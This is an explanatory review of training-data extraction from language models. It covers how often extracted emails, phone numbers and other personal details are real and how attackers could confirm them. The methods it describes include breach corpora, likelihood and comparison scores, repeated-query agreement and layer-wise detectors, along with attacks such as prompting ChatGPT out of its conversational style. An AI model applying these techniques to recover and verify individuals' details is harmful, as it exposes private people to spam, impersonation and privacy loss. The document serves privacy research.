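# Confirming personal information extracted from language models with leaked and public records

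## Background: real and invented personal details in model output

A language model is a statistical model that assigns probabilities to sequences of words and can generate new text. Developers train large language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. These collections contain personal information, which means details tied to an identifiable person, such as an email address, phone number, home address or date of birth. A trained model can output some of these details, and it can also output false details that look the same. Reproducing real details is a privacy problem. Inventing false ones makes the model less reliable, but it also affects privacy because the false details may hide the real ones. They hide them less well if someone can compare the output with leaked databases or public records.

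### How a model produces text, and why it memorizes some of it

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. The decoding method then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps: Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). A phone number is generated the same way, a few digits at a time, and no step checks it against a directory.

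Training adjusts the model to give high probability to the training text by minimizing the loss −log ∏ f(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), where f is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. Carlini and colleagues point out that the perfect solution would be to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set. Large models fall well short of this because the training set is huge and training passes over it only a few times. On average, they predict unseen text about as well as text they trained on. But some training passages receive abnormally high probability, and the model can reproduce them word for word. Researchers call this retention of specific training text "memorization".

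Repetition is a large part of the explanation. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, give the example of an address in an email signature, which recurs in every message its owner sends and in every reply that quotes one. The stage of training also matters. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, consider word-for-word leakage from the first, web-scale stage an overrated threat, because so much varied text dilutes any single item. They worry more about fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller and often private dataset, because that data is repeated many times and is the most recent. Carlini and colleagues were more concerned about web-scale training and called extraction attacks on such models practical.

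A model connected to a search engine or a document store can copy a personal detail from a page it has just retrieved. Mireshghallah and Li classify this as a separate kind of exposure, and it raises different questions from a detail the model learned in training.

### Extraction and hallucination

Extraction means prompting a model to output memorized training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines a training text as extractable if an attacker without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. The paper contrasts this with a laboratory measure, in which the researcher prompts the model with the exact words that preceded the text in training. That measure gives an upper bound on what the model retains, but a real attacker rarely has those words.

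*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes completion, where the model produces the expected text, from extraction, which also requires proof that the text was in the training set. The distinction matters a great deal for personal details. Makhlouf and colleagues observe that a model continuing a sentence that invites the reader to send an email will almost always write something shaped like an address, whether or not the address exists. They therefore count strings with the right format separately from values that they found in the training data. An attacker who can only read the output wants the second count but can get only the first.

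The strings in between are mostly hallucinations, which are plausible in form but false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. For personal information, the term must also cover real details attached to the wrong person, such as a working phone number that belongs to someone other than the person named beside it.

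Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by relating generation to a yes-or-no test. Half the statements in the test are true ones from the training text and half are random plausible errors. A statement is labelled valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. The model's rate of generated errors is at least twice its rate of mislabelling, minus two corrections. One correction is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other is how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text, which they argue is small after the first stage of training.

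For facts that follow no pattern, a model's error rate after pretraining is at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Phone numbers are similar but have far more possible wrong answers. Email addresses often follow a pattern that a model can learn, because many employers build them from the holder's name.

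Later training does not remove this tendency to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know", so developers who optimize for them favour models that give a specific answer even when it is unlikely to be right. Most private individuals are rare in the training data, and *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that hallucination concentrates on such subjects.

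### The claim that invented details protect people

Suppose a model outputs the name Petra Quillfeather, the email address petra.quillfeather@example.com and the phone number 555-0142. (All three are made up, and the domain and number are of a kind reserved for examples.) The model may have copied all three from a signature that appeared hundreds of times in its training data. Or the training data may have contained only the name, and the model built the address from a common naming pattern and invented the number. The address may be right while the number belongs to a stranger, or there may be no such person. The output can look the same in every case, so the text alone doesn't show which details are real.

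This leads to the claim that hallucination is a form of protection. At its strongest, the argument is that most of the details an attacker can extract from a model are false and look no different from the real ones. Any single detail is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, and the attacker could pick out a real one only by chance. On this view, an attacker who needs both a correct address and a correct phone number is even less likely to succeed, unless the model happened to copy the two together.

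How much invented details protect people depends on how much a mistake harms the attacker. If the attacker gains g from a correct detail and loses c from a wrong one, and a share p of details are correct, acting is worthwhile only when p·g exceeds (1 − p)·c. For bulk spam, c is close to zero, so even a low p is enough. Invented details offer more protection against targeted acts such as impersonating a particular person, where one wrong detail can give the attempt away.

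*PrivacyXray* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2025) states that extraction attacks are limited because they cannot verify whether the private information they obtain is accurate. It offers a detector that uses the model's internal states instead. Nasr and colleagues name the same difficulty, testing whether output is training data, as one of the two main obstacles in earlier work. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) add in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* that if a model retains an address but does not connect it with its owner's name, an attacker may find the address by chance but cannot target a chosen person.

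### Outside records as the missing check

He and colleagues attribute the limit to a lack of public datasets of private information to check against, because privacy laws restrict the sharing of such data. This lack constrains researchers much more than it constrains a criminal with a stolen database. That difference leads to the counterclaim that records from elsewhere can show which details are real, even if the text of the output does not. If so, hallucination protects people only from attackers who have nothing except the model.

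Security researchers use the term auxiliary data for any relevant information that an attacker has from a source other than the model. Researchers have long compared model output with outside sources for harmless purposes. Carlini and colleagues searched the web for the passages that their model produced, and Nasr and colleagues matched outputs against a large collection of public web text. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) states almost outright that an attacker who has obtained personal details without knowing whose they are can use public information to link them to their owners. Record linkage, the method for deciding whether two records refer to the same person, is much older than language models.

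Some auxiliary data is lawful and open, such as public registers and directories. Some comes from a breach corpus, a collection of records exposed in one or more data breaches. Have I Been Pwned, a service that lets people check whether a breach exposed their data, defines a breach in its *Frequently Asked Questions* as an incident that inadvertently exposes data in a vulnerable system, usually through weak access controls or software flaws. Exposed records usually spread beyond the original breach. Troy Hunt, in *2 billion email addresses were exposed and we indexed them all*, describes how email addresses and passwords from separate breaches are bundled together, sold and redistributed.

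Breach data is an unreliable reference for confirming personal details. According to Have I Been Pwned, some supposed breaches are assembled from other sources or made up entirely, yet contain working email addresses of real people. The service also warns that its holdings are a small subset of all breached records, so an address missing from them may still have leaked elsewhere. Matches therefore vary in how strongly they support a detail, and failing to find one is weak evidence that the detail is false.

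The choice between claim and counterclaim depends on precision, the share of the details an attacker accepts as real that are real. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) scores the extraction of personal details by precision and by recall, the share of the real details present that the attacker recovers. In an invented example, a model outputs 1,000 name-and-address pairs, of which 50 are correct. An attacker who accepts all of them has a precision of 5 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent. If the attacker keeps only the pairs that agree with a set of outside records, and 30 correct pairs and 10 false ones do, precision rises to 75 per cent and recall falls to 60 per cent. The check does not change how much the model hallucinates. The 10 false pairs that agree with the records by coincidence are chance matches, and whether the counterclaim holds depends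 largely on how many of them there are.

### Existence, association and provenance

"Real" has so far meant three different things. A check may confirm existence (the value is a working phone number or a live address), association (the value belongs to the person named), or provenance (the model learned the value from training data). Confirming one of these often doesn't confirm the others.

In the earlier example of Petra Quillfeather's phone number, suppose the number appears in a leaked customer list that gives numbers and cities but no names. The number exists, or did when the list was compiled. We still don't know whether it is hers, or whether it was in the model's training data, since a random string of digits will sometimes match a number in use. If a better record pairs her name with the email address in the output, the evidence for existence and association is as reliable as that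 record. Provenance is still unknown, because the address is just her first and last name joined by a dot, and anyone who knew the domain could have guessed it.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, base their method on this last gap. They measure how much of a detail the prompt already gives away by dividing the length of the longest run of characters the two share by the length of the detail. They count a correct output as a sign of memorization only when that fraction is low. Huang and colleagues had earlier dropped one company's addresses from their tests because the naming rule made them too easy to predict. Makhlouf and colleagues argue instead that a real address exposes a real person's contact detail whether the model copied it or composed it. Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. An attacker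 who wants to write to Petra needs only association, while a regulator or court asking whether a developer's model disclosed its training data needs provenance above all.

Finding a personal detail in the training data does not prove that it is true. A researcher with access to the training set might find the exact line the model produced, but the web page it was copied from could have been ten years out of date or wrong from the start.

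Outsiders seldom have the training set, so they use membership inference, which Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* as determining whether a record was in a model's training data, given the record and the ability to query the model. Many such tests look for text with unusually low loss, meaning that the model predicts it unusually well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that judging whether the loss is unusually low requires a comparison with the same model trained without the text. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for a commercial model, so they cannot bound the rate of false alarms.

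Zhang and colleagues accept the reproduction of a long passage as sound evidence, on the assumption that a model would almost never produce one by luck. However, Liu and colleagues show that a model can complete a passage even after every copy of it has been removed from the training data, for instance because near-duplicates remained or because the passage followed a predictable pattern. Personal details are harder to confirm than passages because they are shorter. A phone number has ten digits, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted an output as training data only if it matched at least 50 tokens verbatim, a length they chose to rule out accidental overlap.

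## How many extracted details are real, and whose they are

Researchers need a model's training data to tell for certain whether its output matches that data, and most commercial developers keep theirs secret. The clearest counts of real and invented details therefore come from older open models whose developers published their training data.

### Counting against a known training set

Makhlouf and colleagues tested seven such models. Four are Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, two are GPT-Neo models, and the largest, GPT-J, has 6 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The models' developers trained all seven on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, papers and other text. The Pile includes a processed copy of the Enron emails, about half a million messages from an American energy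 company that collapsed in 2001.

The researchers compiled a list of 86,689 real email addresses and 27,262 real phone numbers from these emails. They kept only values that appear both in the original emails and in the Pile's copy, because processing had removed some of the original text. In each run they sent one model 5,000 prompts and collected every string in the replies that had the format of an email address or a ten-digit North American phone number. They counted each string once per run, and counted it as verified if it was on the list. They ran each of three prompt styles three times per model, for a total of 63 runs and 315,000 outputs.

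The prompt styles represent attackers with different amounts of knowledge. One is an email header with every field left blank, which requires knowing only what an email looks like. Another, borrowed from an earlier study by Zeng and colleagues, uses ordinary sentences that lead up to an address or a phone number. The last uses the opening words of real training emails, which an attacker would rarely have.

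With the leading sentences, GPT-Neo-1.3B produced an average of 1,632 different email-like strings per run, of which 27 were on the list. It also produced 939 phone numbers, of which 15 were on the list, so less than 2 per cent matched in both cases. Zeng and colleagues had reported 245 email addresses and 27 phone numbers from the same model and the same number of prompts, without separating real values from invented ones. The two unchecked email counts differ more than sixfold, although the set-ups differed only in details such as how the model sampled words and how the researchers mixed the prompts, which is another reason unchecked counts are a poor measure of leakage.

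Larger models produced many more real addresses. The table gives the average number of verified email addresses per run.

| Model | Blank header | Leading sentences | Real training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7 | 0 | 15 |
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Pythia-410M | 88 | 3 | 75 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 172 | 27 | 163 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 263 | 18 | 184 |
| GPT-J-6B | 374 | 114 | 413 |

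The share of addresses that were real also rose with model size. With the blank header, 1 of 379 addresses from Pythia-70M was on the list (0.3 per cent), against 263 of 6,382 from Pythia-1.4B (4.1 per cent) and 374 of 4,963 from GPT-J-6B (7.5 per cent). The Pythia comparison is the clearest evidence that size matters, because those four models have the same design and were trained on the same data in the same order.

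An attacker who accepted every address from GPT-J would have a measured precision of 7.5 per cent. At that precision, using the addresses is worthwhile only if the attacker gains more than about twelve times as much from a correct address as they lose from a wrong one. That is likely for bulk spam but not for impersonation.

Real training text was hardly any better than the blank header at extracting email addresses. It yielded 413 addresses from GPT-J, against 374 for the blank header, and the blank header did better on the two larger Pythia models. Makhlouf and colleagues think the header works because it resembles the start of the emails in the training data. Real training text helped more with phone numbers, yielding 180 per run from GPT-J, against 76 for the blank header.

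### Why the verified counts are a lower bound

The list covers only Enron. If a model copied an address from a web page elsewhere in the Pile, the researchers counted it as unverified, even though it was real and came from the training data. This undercount is probably larger for the leading sentences, which could just as well come from a website, than for the blank header, which steers the model towards email. A small error in the other direction may have added a few values supplied by the researchers, because the search also covered the prompt in about 1 per cent of the outputs in two repeated runs with real training text.

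An attacker would judge an extracted address by whether it works. An address that appears nowhere in the Pile may still work if the model built it from a naming pattern that happened to be right, and many verified addresses have presumably stopped working because the company collapsed in 2001. The test establishes that a value was in the training data and once belonged to somebody. It doesn't check the name beside the value, so a real phone number attached to the wrong person still counts as verified. The 7.5 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often the model gives the right address for a given person.

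### Why earlier studies reported higher shares

In the first large extraction study, Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 passages from GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had released without its training data. They ranked the passages by several measures meant to identify memorized text and selected 1,800 from the high ranks. For each passage, one of four researchers searched the web and marked the passage as memorized if a non-trivial part of it matched a page exactly. GPT-2's developers later compared all 1,800 with the original training data.

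The researchers found 604 memorized passages, or 33.5 per cent of the selection. Most held impersonal text such as news, software licences and error logs. Excluding news stories, 46 contained the names of individuals. In a separate count, 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. The 33.5 per cent therefore covers passages of every kind. It also depends on the selection, because 604 passages are only 0.1 per cent of the 600,000 that GPT-2 generated. The researchers did not count how many false contact details the model produced alongside the real ones.

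Nasr and colleagues automated the search. They merged four public training collections, including the Pile, into nine terabytes of text and indexed it so they could search for any string. Their main target was gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. When they used extraction methods that had worked on other models, only 0.02 per cent of its output tokens belonged to long passages copied from the collection. They then found a way to make the model drop its conversational style, after which it emitted training text about 150 times as often. They reported the flaw to OpenAI and delayed publication for 90 days.

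They marked everything in 15,000 outputs that looked like a phone or fax number, an email or street address, a social media handle, a web address, or a name and birthday, then looked up each marked string in the nine terabytes. Real personal details turned up in 16.9 per cent of all outputs and in 85.8 per cent of those with apparent personal details, so about one output in five contained something that looked personal.

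ChatGPT's share of real details, 85.8 per cent, is more than ten times GPT-J's 7.5 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the difference between reciting text and writing it. The attack on ChatGPT got the model to recite passages, and a contact detail in a recited passage is usually as genuine as the passage. GPT-J was given a blank email header, which prompts a model to write a new email and fill the sender and recipient lines with likely text.

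The size of the reference text also matters, because a smaller one makes a model look as if it invents more than it does. Nasr and colleagues could confirm details from a large part of the web, whereas Makhlouf and colleagues could confirm only what one company's staff had written or received. Even Nasr and colleagues' nine-terabyte collection had gaps. It contained only 70 of a sample of 494 outputs, while they found 150 by searching the web by hand.

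The two studies also counted different things. Makhlouf and colleagues counted distinct email addresses and phone numbers, so repeats of a famous one did not raise a model's total. Nasr and colleagues counted whole outputs and included names and birthdays. A common name is almost certain to occur somewhere in nine terabytes of text, whether or not the model copied it. Personal details are too short for the 50-token rule that guards against such coincidences in ordinary passages. The 85.8 per cent may therefore overstate copying somewhat, and like the Enron figures, it does not show whether the details belonged to the people named beside them.

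Finally, gpt-3.5-turbo is a different model, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it for many passes over the same text, which increases memorization. No experiment has separated these causes, so the two percentages are best read as describing different situations. Most of the personal details in a model's output are real when it reproduces training text, but few are when it writes new text.

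### Newer models

The Enron test used small models that were released between 2021 and 2023 and not trained to act as assistants. If the trend with size continued, a current model would do better than 7.5 per cent on the same test. But developers now filter their training data and train assistants to refuse requests for private details, and both should reduce the number of real details extracted. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

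Language models still memorize training text. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, describe two attacks that undo a model's assistant training and recover thousands of training passages. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, extracted word-for-word training text from more recent open models, including Llama 3.1. These results cover passages of any kind, so they don't show what share of the personal details in the extracted text is real.

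*PII-Scope* (2025) found that tests which query a model only once per target underestimate how much personal information it leaks. With a more capable attacker and a limited query budget, the extraction rate rose by up to five times. Fine-tuned models leaked more than models that had only been pretrained. A higher extraction rate means better recall, because more of the real details come out, but precision may not improve, because each additional query can also produce a false detail.

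### Repetition and the details that survive

Results differ greatly between people, which the averages don't show. Makhlouf and colleagues counted how often each Enron value occurs in the training data, then counted how many values in each frequency group at least one of the 63 runs had recovered.

| Occurrences in training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
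| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (phones 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

An address that occurred 50 times or more was about 160 times as likely to be recovered as one that occurred once. The recovery rate changes little between 1 and 13 occurrences, then rises steeply. Addresses with 14 or more occurrences make up a fifth of all addresses but 83 per cent of those recovered. The pattern is weaker for phone numbers, where the most repeated fifth makes up 59 per cent of those recovered.

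Rare phone numbers came out more often than rare email addresses, which is odd, since a string of digits ought to be harder to memorize than a name. Some of the recovered phone numbers may be lucky guesses, though the study does not test this. A company's numbers often share their first six digits, and a model that has learned those six has only 10,000 possible endings left. If the company uses many of them, a random ending will sometimes produce a real number.

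Carlini and colleagues had found a similar threshold in GPT-2. They tried to make the model reproduce links from a single web document, which repeated some of them dozens of times. The largest version of GPT-2 produced every link they tested that occurred 33 times or more, and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version produced only the link that occurred 359 times, and only when given the start of it. All the repetition was inside one document, so a detail can be at risk even if it appears on only one web page.

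Even people who aren't famous can have their details repeated often in training data. If an office worker includes her phone number in her email signature, it can appear hundreds of times in an archive like Enron's. A model trained on that archive is much less likely to hallucinate a number for her than for a colleague who never used a signature.

### Why models invent rare facts

There is also a theoretical reason to expect models to invent details where facts are rare in the training data. Under Kalai and colleagues' bound, the share of birthdays a model gets wrong is at least the share that appear only once in that data. The bound builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024).

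Suppose someone reads a large body of text and notes every birthday it mentions. If a fifth of the notes concern birthdays that came up exactly once, then about a fifth of the next batch of notes should concern people who have not come up at all. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. (Nasr and colleagues use it instead to predict how much new memorized text further queries would extract.) A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match the real frequencies, therefore has to assign about a fifth of its probability to birthdays missing from its training data. With no information about those dates, it spreads that probability over the calendar and is nearly always wrong. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model must generate made-up facts of this kind at close to that rate, even if its training data contains no errors. The later paper derives its bound differently,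 by comparison with a yes-or-no test.

The argument, like the later bound, covers only facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for pretraining to make a model invent facts of a kind that usually appear more than once in the training data.

The Enron results are much worse than this minimum. The models recovered fewer than 1 in 100 of the addresses that occurred between 2 and 13 times, and over 90 per cent of the addresses they wrote were not on Makhlouf and colleagues' list. Only about 2 per cent of the addresses on that list occur once, so on this reasoning the models could in principle have been right nearly all the time. The comparison is rough, because the theory concerns answers about a given person, while these models could write any address. Still, the gap suggests that most of what small models invent comes from limited memory, which the theory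 does not cover. Larger models could close much of that gap but would still invent the details of people who appear only once.

### Well-known and ordinary people

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 open models on five facts about each of 200 people: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. Half of the people had a strong web presence, judged by the views, length and number of language editions of their Wikipedia articles, and half had a weak one. For each fact, Staufer compared the probability the model assigned to the true statement with the probabilities it assigned to 100 versions containing false values, adjusting the scores for what the model would predict about an unnamed person and about people with similar-looking names. A fact counted as memorized if the true statement ranked first.

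Llama 3.1-8B ranked the true answer first in 38.8 per cent of cases for the well-known group and 22.4 per cent for the lesser-known one, averaged over 11 ways of phrasing each fact. The other models also did better on the well-known group. If one successful phrasing is enough, Llama's rate for well-known people rises above 80 per cent, which is closer to what an attacker could achieve by rephrasing a question as often as they like. Mistral-Small-24B, a newer model, had memorized no facts about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, compared with 3 of 100 for Llama 3.1-8B. Staufer suspects that Mistral's developers filtered the training data or removed duplicates.

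Even the lesser-known group had entries in Wikidata, the public database from which Staufer drew the facts, so they were better documented than most people. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) let members of the public test a model on themselves. They first tested eight models on 50 kinds of detail for 100 famous people and 100 invented names. On the famous people, Grok-3 scored 0.54 and GPT-5 scored 0.47 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The smallest models scored below 0.2.

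Accuracy varied far more between kinds of detail than those averages show. The large models were right more than 90 per cent of the time about the sex, native language and date of birth of famous people. For net worth, step-parents and medical conditions, precision was often below 20 per cent. The models often gave consistent answers even when they were wrong. When asked for an online account in many different ways, they tended to give the same answer, which was correct about 2 per cent of the time. For phone numbers, several models kept returning just "+1", the North American dialling code.

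Phone numbers were among the most accurate details for three of the eight models and among the least accurate for four others. These results are hard to interpret because the audit accepted any answer that a program that compares the meaning of sentences rated as similar enough to the truth. Such a program might accept a phone number that is close but wrong, even though a single wrong digit means the number reaches somebody else.

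In the second part of the study, 303 adults from 19 EU countries tested GPT-4o on their own names, each choosing three details. Average accuracy was 45 per cent, but it was 60 per cent or more for 11 of the 50 kinds of detail. GPT-4o did best on sex or gender, at 94.4 per cent, followed by sexual orientation, at 82.9 per cent. It scored between 74 and 78 per cent on native language, eye colour and hair colour.

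Much of the accuracy probably comes from guesswork. A first name usually indicates a person's sex, and a full name often suggests a native language. Most people are heterosexual, so always giving that answer would be right most of the time. Accuracy was 50.3 per cent for participants who thought that others could infer their national or cultural background from their name, compared with 28.4 per cent for the rest. Staufer's earlier test also suggests guesswork, because sex or gender scored low once the test corrected for similar-looking names.

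Staufer and Morehouse reply that GPT-4o remained accurate for less common traits such as blue eyes, where guessing the most frequent answer would fail. Their method weakens that reply because it shows the model part of the answer. Participants typed in the true value, and the tool sent the model its first two letters together with 20 random two-letter fragments to complete. The random fragments always contain a vowel, so only the true fragment can be the start of "blue", "brown" or "green". The tool compares the results with those for an unnamed person, which should remove some of the effect, but it ranks answers mainly by how often they come up. Luo and colleagues exclude cues like the true fragment when they measure memorization. The eye-colour result may reflect the hint more than what GPT-4o learned.

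In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, a shorter account of the same project, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) list four ways a model can produce a correct detail. It may have memorized a record, inferred the detail from context, pieced it together from indirect clues in the training data, or defaulted to what is true of most people. They consider these indistinguishable from the output alone. A full date of birth is a partial exception, since they estimate that a random guess would be right less than once in 35,000 tries. The distinction matters less to an attacker than to an auditor, but if a model can guess a detail from a name, the attacker could usually have guessed it without the model.

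Many people share a name, and Staufer and colleagues note that a model may give a private person the attributes of a famous namesake. A model can also mix up details about different people within a single output. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 had written about a real murder but named a victim of an unrelated shooting as the killer. Each name and event in such a text is real, so looking them up one at a time would not reveal the error.

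The audits provide the least evidence about the details most useful to a criminal. Respondents to a separate survey of 155 people were most worried that a model might produce their phone number, home address or medical conditions. When participants in the later study could choose what to test, fewer than 3 per cent picked their phone number or a medical condition, so there is almost no evidence on how often GPT-4o gives an ordinary person's correct phone number.

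## Telling recalled details from invented ones without outside records

An attacker without leaked or public records can use only the model itself to judge whether a detail was recalled or invented. The model tends to behave differently when it reproduces training data than when it guesses, which provides some clues. Each clue requires a different kind of access to the model.

| Clue | What the attacker needs |
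|---|---|
| Probability of the output | The probability of each token, which some services return with the text |
| Comparison with compressed length | Token probabilities and an ordinary compression program |
| Comparison with a second model | Token probabilities from both models |
| Agreement across repeated answers | Text only |
| Internal activations (the numbers computed inside the model) | The model's weights, or control of the computer that runs it |

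Zhu and Yang (2026) point out in *Have You Ever Seen Them?* that many commercial services do not return probabilities. Outsiders using those services can check only whether repeated answers agree.

### Scoring an output by its probability

The simplest score is the average log-likelihood. For an output s of n tokens that follows a text p, it is

LL(s | p) = (1/n) Σ log f(sₜ | p, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁),

where f is again the probability the model gives each token. The score is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the output.

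Suppose a model splits the example phone number 555-0142 into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The average of their natural logarithms is −0.23. The tokens of a second example number, 555-0186, get probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, and their logarithms average −1.80. An attacker who keeps only numbers that average above −1 would accept the first and reject the second.

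An output can also score well because it is easy to predict. Petra Quillfeather's email address would be probable under any model that has learned the usual naming pattern. One correction divides the log-likelihood by the size of the text after compression, which penalizes repetitive text. Another subtracts the log-likelihood under a second model that was not trained on the text. If both models assign Petra's address the same probability, the naming pattern explains the high score.

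Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025), in *EL-MIA*, use look-alike values instead of a second model. They compare a candidate detail e in a context S with N others of the same type:

LLR(e | S) = log P(e | S) − log[(1/N) Σ P(e′ᵢ | S)].

In the example, the full phone number 555-0142 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. If the alternatives average 0.0045, which is the probability of 555-0186, the score is log(0.504/0.0045), or about 4.7. A score near zero would mean that the model gives the candidate about the same probability as the average alternative.

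### Generating candidates and ranking them

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested how well membership inference scores pick out real training text. They gave GPT-Neo-1.3B the first 50 tokens of 1,000 passages, each 100 tokens long and found only once in the Pile. The model wrote 20 candidate continuations per passage, and the researchers used a score to rank them and select one. The selected continuation counted as correct only if all 50 tokens matched the original.

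Plain log-likelihood reached a precision of 50.8 per cent, and the best precision was about 51 per cent, so the ten more elaborate scores added almost nothing, and some did worse. Ranking can't help if the right continuation is missing from the 20 candidates, and when it is there, it is probably already the most probable one. Model size mattered much more. The best precision was 20.2 per cent for a model with 125 million parameters and 70.8 per cent for GPT-J.

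Real attacks would probably do worse, because the benchmark's creators meant the passages to be fairly easy to extract, and attackers seldom have a passage's exact opening.

Since nearly half of the selected continuations were wrong, Al Sahili and colleagues added a step that accepts or rejects each one. The best score, which they designed, compares the probability of the continuation with and without the original opening. Its AUC was 0.88, against 0.83 for log-likelihood. AUC is the chance that a random right continuation scores above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. At a threshold that let through 5 per cent of the wrong continuations, the new score kept 41 per cent of the right ones. At those rates, precision would rise from 51 to about 89 per cent, but the attacker would lose more than half of the right continuations.

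They also tested phone numbers by fine-tuning two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on Enron emails, 2,000 of which contained a phone number. Given the text before the number, Llama reproduced 33.5 per cent of the numbers that appeared once in the fine-tuning data and 73.6 per cent of those that appeared five times. Qwen reproduced 44.8 and 94.4 per cent. Training passed over the data three times, so the models processed even the single copies three times.

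Log-likelihood separated the right phone numbers from the wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91 for both models. This is good evidence that an attacker can identify a real phone number from probability alone, at least when the model was recently fine-tuned on private data and the attacker knows the text leading up to the number.

### Agreement across repeated answers

An attacker who sees only text can estimate the probability of an answer, though slowly, by asking the same question many times. If a model answers 555-0142 nine times out of ten, the probability of that answer is about 0.9. For longer answers, the attacker can measure how similar they are in meaning.

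Zhu and Yang used agreement between a model's answers to test whether it had seen information about a person during training. They took 1,000 people from Wikipedia pages in a public training collection and invented 1,000 others by joining halves of real names. For each person, they gave the model the name and 20 clues, such as related people and places, and asked who the person was. They then varied the question, for example by reordering the clues, and measured how similar the answers were.

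The AUC reached 0.97 on OpenLLaMA-7B, a model trained on that collection. The best method recognized 72.5 per cent of the real people while wrongly accepting 1 per cent of the invented ones. The AUC was still 0.94 on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model trained as an assistant.

The design probably makes the task easier than it would be in practice. The clues about a real person all came from that person's page, while each clue about an invented person came from a different page. Clues that fit together might produce steadier answers even if the model had learned nothing about the person. The real people were also well documented. A model can learn about someone without learning their phone number, so the result doesn't show that any particular detail is correct.

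Agreement between a model's repeated answers has worked much less well for individual details. A study by He and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, an established consistency check, on models they had fine-tuned on invented personal data. It was right 62 per cent of the time on average, and slightly worse than chance on one model.

A consistent answer can be wrong for several reasons. Under greedy decoding, a model gives the same answer to the same question every time, however low that answer's probability. Even with random sampling, a model may repeatedly give a typical answer, as models did in Staufer and Morehouse's audit when asked for online accounts. It may also have memorized an outdated page or a namesake's details, in which case the answer is recalled but still false. Responses can also be similar without containing any recalled details. Zhu and Yang found that Qwen often responded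 to invented people by remarking that the clues seemed unrelated, so its responses resembled one another even though it had no information about the names.

High probability can mislead in the same way. In an example from He and colleagues, Llama-3-8B assigned a probability of 0.90 to the first token of a wrong phone number for an invented person, but only 0.45 to the first token of another invented person's correct email address. A cut-off between those values would have kept the wrong answer and rejected the right one.

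### Signals inside the model

The two answers differed more clearly in the model's earlier layers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in the case of Llama-3-8B, and normally converts only the last layer's output into token probabilities. He and colleagues apply the same conversion to every layer l:

Pˡ = softmax(U hˡ).

Here hˡ is the layer's internal state, U is the matrix that turns that state into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the correct email address, the same token was the most probable in all of the last five layers, with a probability above 0.97 in four of them. For the wrong phone number, the most probable token kept changing.

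Their detector, PrivacyXray, combines four measures:

- how similar in meaning the leading tokens are from one layer to the next
- how similar the leading tokens are to each other within a layer
- the probabilities of the leading tokens in every layer
- the lowest, highest and average probability of the tokens in the finished answer

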